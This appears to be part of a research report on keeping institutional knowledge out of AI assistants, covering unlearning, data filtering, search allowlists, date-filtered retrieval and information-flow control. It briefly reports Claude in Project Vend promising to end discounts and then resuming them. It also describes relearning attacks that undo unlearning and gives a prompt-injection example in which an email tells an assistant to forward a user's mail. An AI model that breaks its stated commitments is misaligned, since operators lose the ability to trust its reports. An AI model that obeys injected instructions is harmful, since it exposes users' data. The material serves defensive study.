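Anthropic tried the same kind of task with real customers in Project Vend, where Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. An employee pointed out that discounts for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claude agreed with this feedback and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering discounts again within days.

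The shop did considerably better in a second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to making Claude follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People had worked out these procedures and given them to Claude, so the improvement is weak evidence that Claude learned from its own experience.

More recent simulations remain difficult. In *AutoVend* (2026), models manage a network of vending machines and pay for each restocking visit. Four of the five models tested did worse than a simple set of inventory rules. The paper also describes newer tests with online shops, in which some results arrive late. The delay makes learning harder, because a model may have changed its prices several times before a payment arrives and can't easily tell which decision led to it.

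### Carrying lessons from one job to the next

Persistent memory determines how many answers an assistant can combine. If it gets two decisions from Dana on each job, it could have the ten bits it needs about her limit after five jobs, whereas without memory it never has more than two. The note it saves might be a single line: "Eastfield: approved 49,000, refused 51,000." Drexler's policy of restarting each task from the same saved state resets *T* to zero.

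Ordinary memory tests don't show whether a model can make good use of such notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that they typically ask questions about earlier conversations, without checking whether the model does its next task better. The exam instead gives agents a fixed sequence of workplace tasks, and it covers eleven model variants in 17 configurations. The models' weights stay frozen, but the software around them keeps any reusable material they build up. A developer could also fine-tune the model on its collected experience.

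*Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to CL-bench, tries to separate what a model learns during the tasks from what it already knew. Otherwise, a stronger model could score higher just because it was better at every task from the start. Each series of tasks therefore contains a hidden pattern. Experts checked that the pattern was specific to the series, and the model can't know it from its training. A model can improve on later tasks only by discovering the pattern in earlier ones.

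*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists the six subjects as software engineering, signal processing, epidemic forecasting, database querying, strategic games and demand forecasting. Demand forecasting is the closest to institutional knowledge, but none of the six requires a model to work out who in an organisation can approve what. The paper also describes FutureSim, in which agents forecast world events as the news comes out, which probably involves more knowledge of institutions.

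Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's method of changing partners would be useful in such tests. Researchers could let an assistant take notes over 50 jobs for one simulated client, then give it those notes and a new client with different rules. If it did no better than an assistant without notes, it would have learned only about the first client. If it found the new client's spending limit much faster than the assistant without notes, it would have learned something general about how clients make decisions, and deleting only the notes on Eastfield would not remove that knowledge.

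Deleting every note may not be enough either, because other records, such as the catalogue of reusable designs in Drexler's outline, can reveal the same information. Suppose only approved designs go into the Eastfield catalogue, and the most expensive of its 200 condensers cost 49,800. A newly restarted assistant that can see the prices then has good evidence of Dana's limit before it submits anything.

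## Fine-tuning and other weight updates

If the developer has trained the heat-exchanger assistant on its past jobs, restarting it and deleting its notes will remove little of what it learned. That knowledge is in its weights, where nobody can read or delete it line by line.

Fine-tuning works in the same way as the original training but uses much less text. Suppose the text includes "Dana can approve up to 50,000". The model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it, and the training software then changes every weight slightly:

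*new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss*

The *loss* is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability. The slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. After enough steps, the model can complete the sentence from memory.

Each weight helps produce many sentences, so training on one sentence can change how the model handles others. How much excluded knowledge this brings back depends on whether the developer suppressed knowledge the model had learned or the model never learned it.

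### Suppressed knowledge

Unlearning takes much less compute than filtering because the developer can start with a finished model. Many methods reverse the training step on the unwanted text, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it, and train normally on other text to preserve the model's general ability.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of unconnected events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them, 628 in all, and tested it on the rest. The retraining facts gave no clue to the test facts, so any large improvement had to come from knowledge still in the weights. With every method they tried, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after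 the same retraining.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books. They then fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and it could name her again. This kind of attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after further unlearning.

These results suggest that unlearning mostly teaches a model a general habit of not producing certain answers. Training on some of the suppressed facts weakens this habit, so the other suppressed facts come back too.

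Even training on unrelated text can restore knowledge that a model was made to unlearn. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They had a model unlearn ten invented authors, then tried to restore the authors' names with two kinds of harmless training data. One kind gave other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the suppressed questions. In one comparison, the facts restored nothing, while the questions restored names after a few training steps. They found that training on sentences with the same form changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the suppressed sentences would.

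Suppose a developer has made the assistant unlearn sentences such as "The permit officer for Eastfield is M. Ortega". If a customer then fine-tunes it on maintenance records with similarly structured sentences, such as "The lead engineer for pump 3 is J. Lind", the assistant might recover the permit officer's name, even if the records don't mention permits. Yoon and colleagues reduced this problem by paraphrasing the unwanted sentences in many ways before unlearning them.

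Unlearning also seems easier to reverse when it worsens the model's performance on other text. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning usually reversed only the unlearning that occurred after the model's loss on other text had risen by more than 0.1%. Developers would find it hard to stay below this limit when removing institutional knowledge, because engineering uses some of the same concepts.

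Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a common unlearning method on questions about hazardous biology. After unlearning, the model answered 26% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. Relearning from 60 examples raised its accuracy to 63%, but a model treated with a hardened version of the method reached only 36%. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the model produced by the best variant stayed close to one that had never trained on the removed data, even after fine-tuning on a tenth of that data.

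Both tests used very little relearning data, so they don't show that the methods would withstand a determined customer. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls current solutions immature. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also says that current methods lack robustness, and that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo the unlearning.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

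Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to remove more of the suppressed knowledge. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only model, on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights still held knowledge that no longer appeared in its outputs.

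Lee and colleagues also trained a new network with random weights on the English-only model's outputs. Unlike the earlier network, it then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called *distillation*, which developers already use to make smaller, cheaper models.

This suggested a practical method, which is to suppress the knowledge in the usual way and then distil the result into a new network. It costs a great deal of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network instead of replacing it:

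*damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise*

The old network stays intact when α is 0 and is completely erased when α and β are both 1. The software then trains the damaged network to imitate the suppressed version from before the damage. A larger α made the knowledge harder to restore, but the repair required more computation. At its strongest setting, the method produced a network that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

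It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. This would be a large advantage with institutional knowledge because it is hard to label. However, the new network learns from whatever the old one still does. In an arithmetic test, distillation worked less well after an unlearning method that had left more of the unwanted ability in place. If a suppressed model's outputs still show that large purchases need approval, the copy will probably learn this too.

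The method also worked less well on Google's Gemma 2, an existing commercial-scale model with 2 billion parameters. It made hazardous knowledge harder to restore, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training.

### Knowledge the model never had

A model whose training data was filtered to remove a subject has no earlier knowledge of it to recover, so it has to learn the subject from new data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology papers.

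*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of teaching models the data left out of their pretraining. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without proteins from viruses, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Average performance recovered at every size. Even the largest model needed less than $80 of computing time, but the cost rose steeply with size and might become an obstacle for much larger models.

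| What the model lacked | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, suppressed | 60 examples | Accuracy rose from 26% to 63% |
| Assorted facts, suppressed | 628 other facts | At least 88% of the original accuracy returned |
| Hazardous biology, never learned | About 300 million tokens | Partial recovery |
| Viral proteins, never learned | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Full recovery on average |

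The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but the gap is very large. It matters less financially. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 300-million-token runs would cost about $50, assuming the data is already available.

A similar result comes from Evo 2, a DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes improved some of the abilities the exclusion was meant to limit. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it isn't known how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

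The amount of data needed to train the heat-exchanger assistant would depend on what it has to learn. If each job produces a 30,000-token record, a firm would need 10,000 jobs to collect 300 million tokens, which may be roughly what it takes to teach a model a whole subject. Particular facts need far less. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays, and it reached 98% accuracy. A firm's list of who can approve what is shorter than that list of birthdays and no harder to memorise.

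The protein results suggest that facts of this kind don't generalize far. When the researchers filtered out data on only some groups of viruses, performance on other groups hardly changed, so the models must have relied mainly on each group's own data. Similarly, training on one city's procurement records might teach the assistant little about another city's thresholds, though general concepts would probably carry over.

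### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn something in training that nobody wrote down. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement named the country. Afterwards the model could often answer that City 50337 was Paris, say which country it was in and name a food eaten there, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

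Four other tasks gave similar results. In one, models saw individual coin flips and could then state how biased the coin was. In another, they saw inputs and outputs of a mathematical function and could write down its definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the researchers successfully repeated one task with the open-weight model Llama 3.

GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in its context and didn't let it reason in writing. Lampinen and colleagues found the reverse for facts that a document states outright. But fine-tuning had far more examples, about 5,000 for each hidden city, and the researchers chose tasks that would show what fine-tuning could do.

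An approvals log has the same structure as the list of distances:

- Order 4417, condenser, 49,200, signed D.
- Order 4418, condenser, 61,000, referred to B.
- Order 4419, gaskets, 3,100, signed D.

None of the entries states a spending limit, but a model fine-tuned on thousands of them might be able to infer that D can approve purchases of up to about 50,000.

This may not happen often. The models failed to learn some of the functions even from thousands of examples on a single narrow subject, and a real log contains many unrelated patterns. The Paris result also depended on what GPT-3.5 already knew about geography. An assistant without institutional knowledge could learn where the signatures change from D to B but might not realise that B is a board.

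### How a deployed system's weights change

Weights change in the ordinary course of business, usually because somebody wants the system to do its job better.

| Route | What the model trains on | Commercial use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer fine-tuning | Examples that a customer uploads | Established |
| Training on logs | Past conversations and jobs | Established, though business contracts often rule it out |
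| Reinforcement learning on real tasks | Attempts at a task and a score for each | In use, notably for programming |
| Test-time training | The documents for the current job | Apparently still mostly research |
| Self-editing | Training examples that the model writes for itself | Apparently still mostly research |

Customer fine-tuning is the simplest case. Treutlein and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, and Hu and colleagues point out that such services let people retrain a model without having access to its weights. A firm that wants the assistant to follow its drawing conventions might upload 500 finished projects, which would also include the clients, the prices and the reasons for each revision.

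Logs contain even more. The record of a single job might include the forwarded email about Dana, the assistant's questions, three rejected designs and the note approving the fourth. A developer who trains a model on 10,000 such records to improve its designs also trains it on a detailed account of how several hundred organisations buy equipment, even if nobody meant to collect that information.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, the software scores the result, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. In 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor said it had retrained its code-suggestion model based on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. If the heat-exchanger assistant were trained on client approvals in this way, it would learn to favour whatever gets approved. Deleting every name from the logs wouldn't prevent this, because the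 score itself contains information about the client.

In *test-time training*, the software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the material for one job. If it discards the copy afterwards, the knowledge is lost too. A *self-editing* model turns what it reads into training examples and permanently updates its own weights. A procurement guide that a user attached for one afternoon could then affect every later job, and the developer might not know the guide existed.

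### Controls on updates

The simplest control is not to offer fine-tuning, though this is impossible with an open-weight model. It also doesn't restrict the developer's own updates, which may use many customers' logs at once.

A less drastic option is to store each customer's fine-tuning in a small separate set of weights, which the provider can load only for that customer and delete when the contract ends. What the assistant learns about Eastfield then doesn't reach other clients. But these small sets are enough to undo unlearning. Hu and colleagues showed this using them in all their experiments.

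Developers can also screen the training data. This works much better if the model never had the knowledge, because training on harmless text can restore knowledge that a developer has only suppressed. Screening each document separately would miss a pattern such as the one in the approvals log, because no single entry reveals the limit.

Training on permitted data can also improve a forbidden skill. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it got better at predicting how mutations affect viral ones. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same training, and it stayed ahead. By analogy, training the assistant to complete inspection reports might make it better at completing tender forms.

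The larger difficulty with business logs is that a strict screen would delete most of each record, leaving only the final design and a few physical requirements. That might be enough to teach better engineering, but the developer would lose the clients' explanations of what was wrong with the rejected designs.

Finally, the developer can test for excluded knowledge after every update and go back to the previous weights if the test finds any. Going back also discards the update's improvements. For a model that changes several times a day, the tests would have to be automatic.

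Ordinary questions can miss suppressed knowledge completely, as Lee and colleagues showed with their bilingual model. In Deeb and Roger's stricter test, the developer would retrain a copy of the model on some of the excluded facts, such as the permit fees of 600 towns, and check whether it could then state the fees of other towns. Deeb and Roger warn that this takes more resources than asking questions and that a model could still pass while hiding each fact separately. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't be used for much of what matters about institutions. For example, someone who knows how one country's tenders work can guess a good deal about another's.

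Any such test covers only the knowledge that its writers thought to include. A developer could prepare questions about procurement law in advance, but it could ask about Dana's limit only if it already knew that Dana existed, and its contract with the waterworks may forbid it to look for that information. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that existing evidence can't establish that removed knowledge won't return through later updates or outside stores such as memory.

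## Closed corpora, allowlists and filtered search

Even if nobody updates the heat-exchanger assistant's weights, its operator has to decide what it can look up. The strictest option is to give it no documents, only a tool that checks its work. Progressively looser options are a fixed collection of documents, a list of approved websites, and the whole web with a filter on the results. Each step makes the assistant more useful and gives it access to more information about institutions.

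### A proof checker as the only tool

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, has almost no contact with the outside world while it works. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it interacts with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean shows AlphaProof what it can assume and what it still has to prove. AlphaProof proposes a *tactic*, a command that advances the proof by one step. Lean tries to run the tactic and shows the result. This repeats until the proof is complete or time runs out.

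AlphaProof still learns a great deal at runtime. For the hardest problems, it generates millions of variants and updates its weights by training on them. It learns only mathematics this way, because Lean gives it feedback only on mathematics.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored at silver-medal level, though it needed days of computation. Newer systems built around Lean do better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), one called Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, and another, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs that had won a Fields Medal. Aristotle reasons in ordinary language as well as in Lean.

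AlphaProof's isolation doesn't extend to its training, which began with about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Public code often includes licence terms and company names. AlphaProof also needs each problem translated into Lean. Experts translated the test problems, and a language model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million training problems.

The closest equivalent for the heat-exchanger assistant would be a flow simulator, which returns only temperatures and pressures. Unlike Lean, a simulator can't guarantee that a design is right. It also can't supply measurements that nobody has entered, such as how fast a particular alloy corrodes in river water.

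### A library of scientific papers

The assistant could find corrosion rates in a *closed corpus*, a fixed and reviewed collection of documents that is the only thing it can search. Some AI research assistants come close to this. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) answers questions from 45 million open-access papers. It splits the papers into 250-word blocks, finds the 100 closest in meaning to the question and passes the best ones to a language model. The model drafts an answer with citations, lists up to three improvements, searches again if something is missing, and revises the draft.

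Scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to answers written by experts 51% of the time when it used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and 70% when it used GPT-4o. They preferred the answers of GPT-4o without the papers only 32% of the time, and it invented between 78% and 90% of its citations. These models are old now, but the result suggests that an assistant restricted to scientific papers can still be good at science.

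OpenScholar also searches outside its own corpus. It fetches abstracts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and runs a web search restricted to academic sites. *Medea* (2026) describes a biology agent that similarly searches two large indexes of papers and uses OpenScholar to combine the findings.

People also could not review all 45 million papers. At one minute per paper, that would take 750,000 hours, or about 375 years of full-time work. A reviewed corpus for the heat-exchanger assistant might contain a few thousand papers and datasheets, and it would sometimes lack information on the alloy that a job needs.

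Even a corpus of scientific papers contains a good deal about institutions, including the authors' employers and funding agencies. The first page of *OpenScholar* lists five universities, a research institute and Meta. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about testing how well models predict events, lists the prices of 15 models, converts yuan into dollars and reports invoices totalling $830.80. An assistant that read only this paper could learn that companies charge by quantity, that some charge a higher rate for long inputs and that customers receive bills.

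An operator could remove some of this material automatically. Affiliations and funding statements usually appear in predictable places, so software that already splits papers into blocks could leave them out. Costs are harder to remove because they can be part of the science. A study of condenser tubing might recommend an alloy because it is cheaper. A general academic collection will also include journals of economics, law and management unless someone excludes them.

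The main advantage of a closed corpus is that it doesn't change by itself. An operator who finds a procurement guide in it only has to delete it once, and earlier checks remain valid until somebody adds documents.

### Lists of approved websites

An *allowlist* gives the assistant access to live websites, but only those on the list. AI companies offer this as a setting in their search tools. Developers using OpenAI's tool can list up to 100 allowed domains or 100 blocked ones, according to its *Web search* guide. Anthropic's *web search tool* has similar settings. Google lets developers restrict one of its tools to 20 domains or exclude up to 2,000.

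OpenAI's tool can also list every URL the model consulted, which gives a supervisor a fuller record than the citations in the answer. Another setting restricts the tool to stored copies of pages instead of the live web, but nobody has necessarily reviewed those copies.

OpenAI's example of an allowlist is for medical questions. It contains five sources, all run by public bodies: a database of medical papers, a register of clinical trials, and the sites of the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. The list would be a sensible way to keep out unreliable medical advice, but it would be poor at keeping out institutional knowledge. For example, the site of one of the agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, explains how companies get a drug approved.

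An allowlist filters by web address, but the operator wants to filter by subject. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools automatically include subdomains, so a developer who allows a university's domain for its heat-transfer laboratory probably also allows its purchasing office. The developer could list only the laboratory's subdomain, but that wouldn't help with a tube manufacturer that publishes corrosion data and terms of sale on the same site.

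Setup mistakes can also defeat the restriction. OpenAI still accepts an older version of its search tool that doesn't support domain filters and ignores the setting for stored copies. The newer version can draw on live feeds from other companies, including one for finance, so an operator would need to check that these are off.

An allowlist doesn't have to make an assistant much worse at science, since OpenScholar did well with a web search restricted to academic sites. How much institutional knowledge an allowlist keeps out depends on which sites the operator picks and what the sites' owners publish on them later.

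### Exam answers on other sites

A blocklist gives much weaker protection than an allowlist because it lets in every site that nobody thought to block. For example, researchers often publish test questions and answers online, so a search agent can find the answers during a test unless the sites hosting them are blocked.

Han and colleagues (2025) described this problem and looked for it by checking whether agents had opened pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that forums, question banks and exam-preparation sites also carry the answers. They tested agents, mainly Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. In one case, the agent was working through a question when it opened a page on the study site Chegg that gave the answer, which it immediately adopted.

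The frequency of such leaks varied widely. The agent found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but for about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another older set. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The agents could already answer many of the questions, so finding the answer often made no difference to the score.

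*Agent2World* (2025) is a counterexample. It checked everything a web-search agent retrieved while writing formal descriptions of simulated environments, and found no run of ten words that also appeared in the reference solutions. The check would have missed a paraphrase, but probably few websites discuss such solutions. Institutional knowledge is much more like the older exam questions. Thousands of sites explain how to bid for a public contract, so blocking the best-known ones would achieve little.

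These restrictions also depend on the network enforcing them. Network restrictions on AI agents failed in 2026, most notably in the Hugging Face hacking incident, on which *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites reports by OpenAI and the testing organisation METR.

### Hiding everything after a date

The best measurements of filtered search come from research on forecasting. To avoid waiting years to check a model's predictions, researchers ask about events that have already happened and try to hide everything that became known after a certain date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates leaks through retrieved material from leaks through training data, which matches the distinction between excluding knowledge from the running system and excluding it from the weights.

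Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filters keep out later information. The researchers had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each of 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set the filter to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. Another model scored each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (gives the answer), and a score of 3 or more counted as a major leak.

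| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The scoring model's scores exactly matched those of human reviewers on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The individual figures are therefore approximate, but the errors are much too small to account for the filters' poor results.

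El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped a model forecast. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer, the model scored 0.244 without any pages. About 74 clean pages per question left the score almost unchanged at 0.242, while about five pages with major leaks improved it to 0.108. Removing most of the forbidden pages may help little if the few that remain contain the answer.

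The later information got in by four routes, all of which have likely equivalents for institutional knowledge.

| Route | Example from the audit | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Updated pages | A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023 | A tube manufacturer adds ordering terms to a technical page |
| Related content | A 2016 article appeared beside a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023 | A heat-transfer article appears beside news of a city's tender |
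| Unreliable metadata | A page with a last-updated date of 2020 stated that Finland joined NATO in 2023 | A website files a permit guide under "engineering" |
| Missing information | A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 included no war | A manual still has the heading "Approvals" after a filter has removed the text |

Leaks were more common with older cutoffs. On Google, 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, presumably because owners had more time to update the older pages. An allowlist could become less reliable in the same way if a site's pages change after an operator approves it.

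### Adding a second model as a filter

*OracleProto* uses a stricter filter than a search engine's date setting. It gives the forecasting model up to four searches per question, and each goes through the following steps:

1. The forecasting model writes a search query. It can't set anything else.
2. The surrounding software adds a cutoff date, the day before the question's recorded answer date, and sends both to a search service. The forecasting model has no way to change the date.
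3. The search service returns up to five results that it dates to the cutoff or earlier.
4. A second language model receives the cutoff and each result's title, address, publication date and text. Its instructions are to drop any result that mentions something after the cutoff, even a scheduled event or a prediction, and to drop it when in doubt.
5. If the second model fails to give a valid verdict, the software tries again and eventually drops the result.
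6. The software passes the remaining results to the forecasting model. It removes dropped results completely, including their titles, and if none remain it also deletes the search service's own summary.

The second model never receives the question or the correct answer. If it did, it might drop legitimate evidence just because the evidence pointed to the correct answer.

Ma and colleagues measured the remaining leakage in a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter. Another model flagged 137 of them as stating facts from after the cutoff. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others, so the reported leakage rate is 1.37%. Because people checked only 1,000 of the unflagged results, the model could still have missed leaks in about 0.3% of them, which would put the true rate at up to roughly 1.7%.

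The filter made about 333,000 calls, which would cost about $114 at public prices, or 15% of the cost of the forecasting models' own calls.

The filter loses much more information. In a comparison of four models, it kept only 40% to 43% of the results. Filtered search still raised the models' forecasting scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 11 to 19 points over no search. Scores were another 13 to 16 points higher with only the date restriction. Some of this further gain came from leaks, but some may have come from harmless results that the filter had removed. In one case, the filter wrongly dropped a page from September 2025 as too late for an April 2026 cutoff.

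A filter can apply its date rule correctly and still let the answer through. For a question about the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, the filter kept a race report that named the top three drivers. The report was dated on the last permitted day, so keeping it followed the rule, but the cutoff was too late.

### How small leaks add up

A leak rate of 1.37% sounds low, but a search agent reads many results. If each result leaks independently, the chance of at least one leak among *n* results is

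*1 − (1 − 0.0137)^n*

At *OracleProto*'s leak rate of 1.37% per result, the chance of at least one leak in 20 results is 1 − 0.9863²⁰, or about 24%. In 500 results, the chance is over 99%, and the expected number of leaks is about seven. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, with five results each. If a filter kept two of every five results, an agent would see 500 results after about 11 such questions. To keep the chance of any leak in 500 results below 10%, the leak rate would have to be about 1 in 4,700, which is about 65 times lower than *OracleProto*'s rate.

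The independence assumption is probably wrong, because leaks tend to cluster. The search engine may return the same page for several queries, or a subject may have attracted heavy coverage after the cutoff. The audit of date filters gives some evidence of clustering. On Google, 41% of questions had at least one page that gave the answer. If such pages had been scattered at random, those questions would have averaged about 1.3 each. The 93 questions in the forecasting experiment averaged 2.6.

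Clustering makes a leak less likely on any one job but larger when it happens. The calculation also counts every leak, however trivial. The next table compares the original estimate with two hypothetical alternatives. In one, leaks always come in groups of five. In the other, they are independent, but only one in ten contains anything useful to the system.

| Results read | Independent leaks | Leaks in groups of five | One leak in ten useful |
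|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| 100 | 75% | 24% | 13% |
| 500 | over 99% | 75% | 50% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 94% |

The assumptions matter a lot for one short job but very little for a system that searches for months. This is another reason to clear the assistant's memory between jobs, so that a leaked page can affect only the job in which it arrived.

An agent can also make further leaks more likely by acting on an earlier one. Suppose a page that gets through the filter mentions a "bid bond". The assistant can then search for that term, and every result will be about public purchasing. The filter now has to catch a whole page of relevant results instead of an occasional stray one.

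### Why a subject is harder to filter than a date

A date is an unusually clear boundary because an event happened either before it or after it, and reviewers can usually settle a disagreement by looking up when the event happened. The second model in *OracleProto* needs only one date, whereas a filter for institutional knowledge would need a definition of that knowledge, and reviewers would still disagree about texts like the pressure-vessel code. Even with dates, Ma and colleagues used two standards, since their filter removed announcements of future events but their audit allowed them.

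Institutional material is also far more widespread than later information, which appeared in about a third of the pages in the date audit. Nearly every technical page mentions some organisation, so a filter that dropped all such pages would leave the assistant almost nothing to read. A filter that allowed passing mentions would let in many small facts about organisations, none of which would count as a leak. Removing sentences instead of pages would keep more of the engineering content, but the gaps might reveal what was removed.

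In one respect, a subject filter has an easier task than a filter for forecasting questions. A forecasting question has a single answer, which one leaked sentence can reveal. A plan that works through several organisations needs many facts, so a leaked tender threshold contributes very little to it. A leaked explanation of a general concept, such as a guarantee, would do more damage.

Nobody appears to have measured the leak rate of a filter for institutional knowledge, and it is probably higher than 1.37%. An operator would get more from an imperfect filter by running it once over a fixed library than by running it on new search results every day. At a leak rate of 1.37%, a filtered library of 5,000 documents would contain about 70 leaks. People could find most of them by reading the whole library, which would take about 83 hours at a minute per document, and the documents they removed would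 stay out.

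## Information-flow control on what reaches the model

A filter on search results estimates whether each page covers a forbidden subject. With *information-flow control*, someone labels data beforehand by its origin or content, and ordinary software outside the model enforces where data with each label may go. If the heat-exchanger assistant may not receive anything labelled "commercial", the software withholds a supplier's price with that label, however the assistant requests it.

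The theory of information-flow control dates from the 1970s, when the usual example was a military computer with secret files. Developers have recently started applying it to language models for a different purpose.

### Labels, and the leaks that remain

An ordinary permission system controls who can open a file, but not where the contents go afterwards. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed labelling all stored data and updating the labels as programs combine the data. In one example, a computer holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label lists some, all or none of these categories, and data may move only to a place whose label includes every category in the data's label. If a program combines a medical record with a financial one, the result carries both categories, so it can't go into a file labelled only for medical data. Any two labels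 have a smallest label that covers both, one of the properties that make the arrangement a *lattice*.

A supplier's datasheet could work the same way. An alloy's conductivity would be labelled "technical" and its price "commercial". If a program used both to calculate the cost per watt of heat transferred, the result would carry both labels. An assistant cleared only for technical data could receive the conductivity but not the price or the cost per watt.

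Information can also leak when no program copies it. Denning's example is an instruction that sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* started as 1, anyone who reads *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was 0, even if the instruction didn't change *b*. She called this an *implicit flow*. Suppose the supplier's software leaves tubes above a certain price out of its list. The assistant never receives a price, but it can tell which tubes are expensive by which ones are missing.

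Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a stricter standard called *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. If all the first group's commands were deleted from the system's history, the second group's outputs would have to stay exactly the same. For the assistant, the equivalent check is to change every price in the supplier's database and repeat the job. If anything the assistant receives changes, as the list with missing tubes would, prices are leaking.

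Many useful programs fail too. A login screen has to reveal whether a password is correct, so what it displays depends on the secret. Quantitative versions of the theory therefore measure how many bits a program leaks. The upper limit is the same as for a client's approvals and refusals. A login attempt reveals at most one bit, and usually far less, because a wrong guess rules out only one password.

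### Two models, one of which never reads the data

Language models created a new reason to control information flow, which is *prompt injection*. An attacker hides instructions in data that a model will read. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the user's mail to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and it may follow the instructions in both.

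Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant into two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them. To summarise an email, the controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2, so that the privileged model handles only the names.

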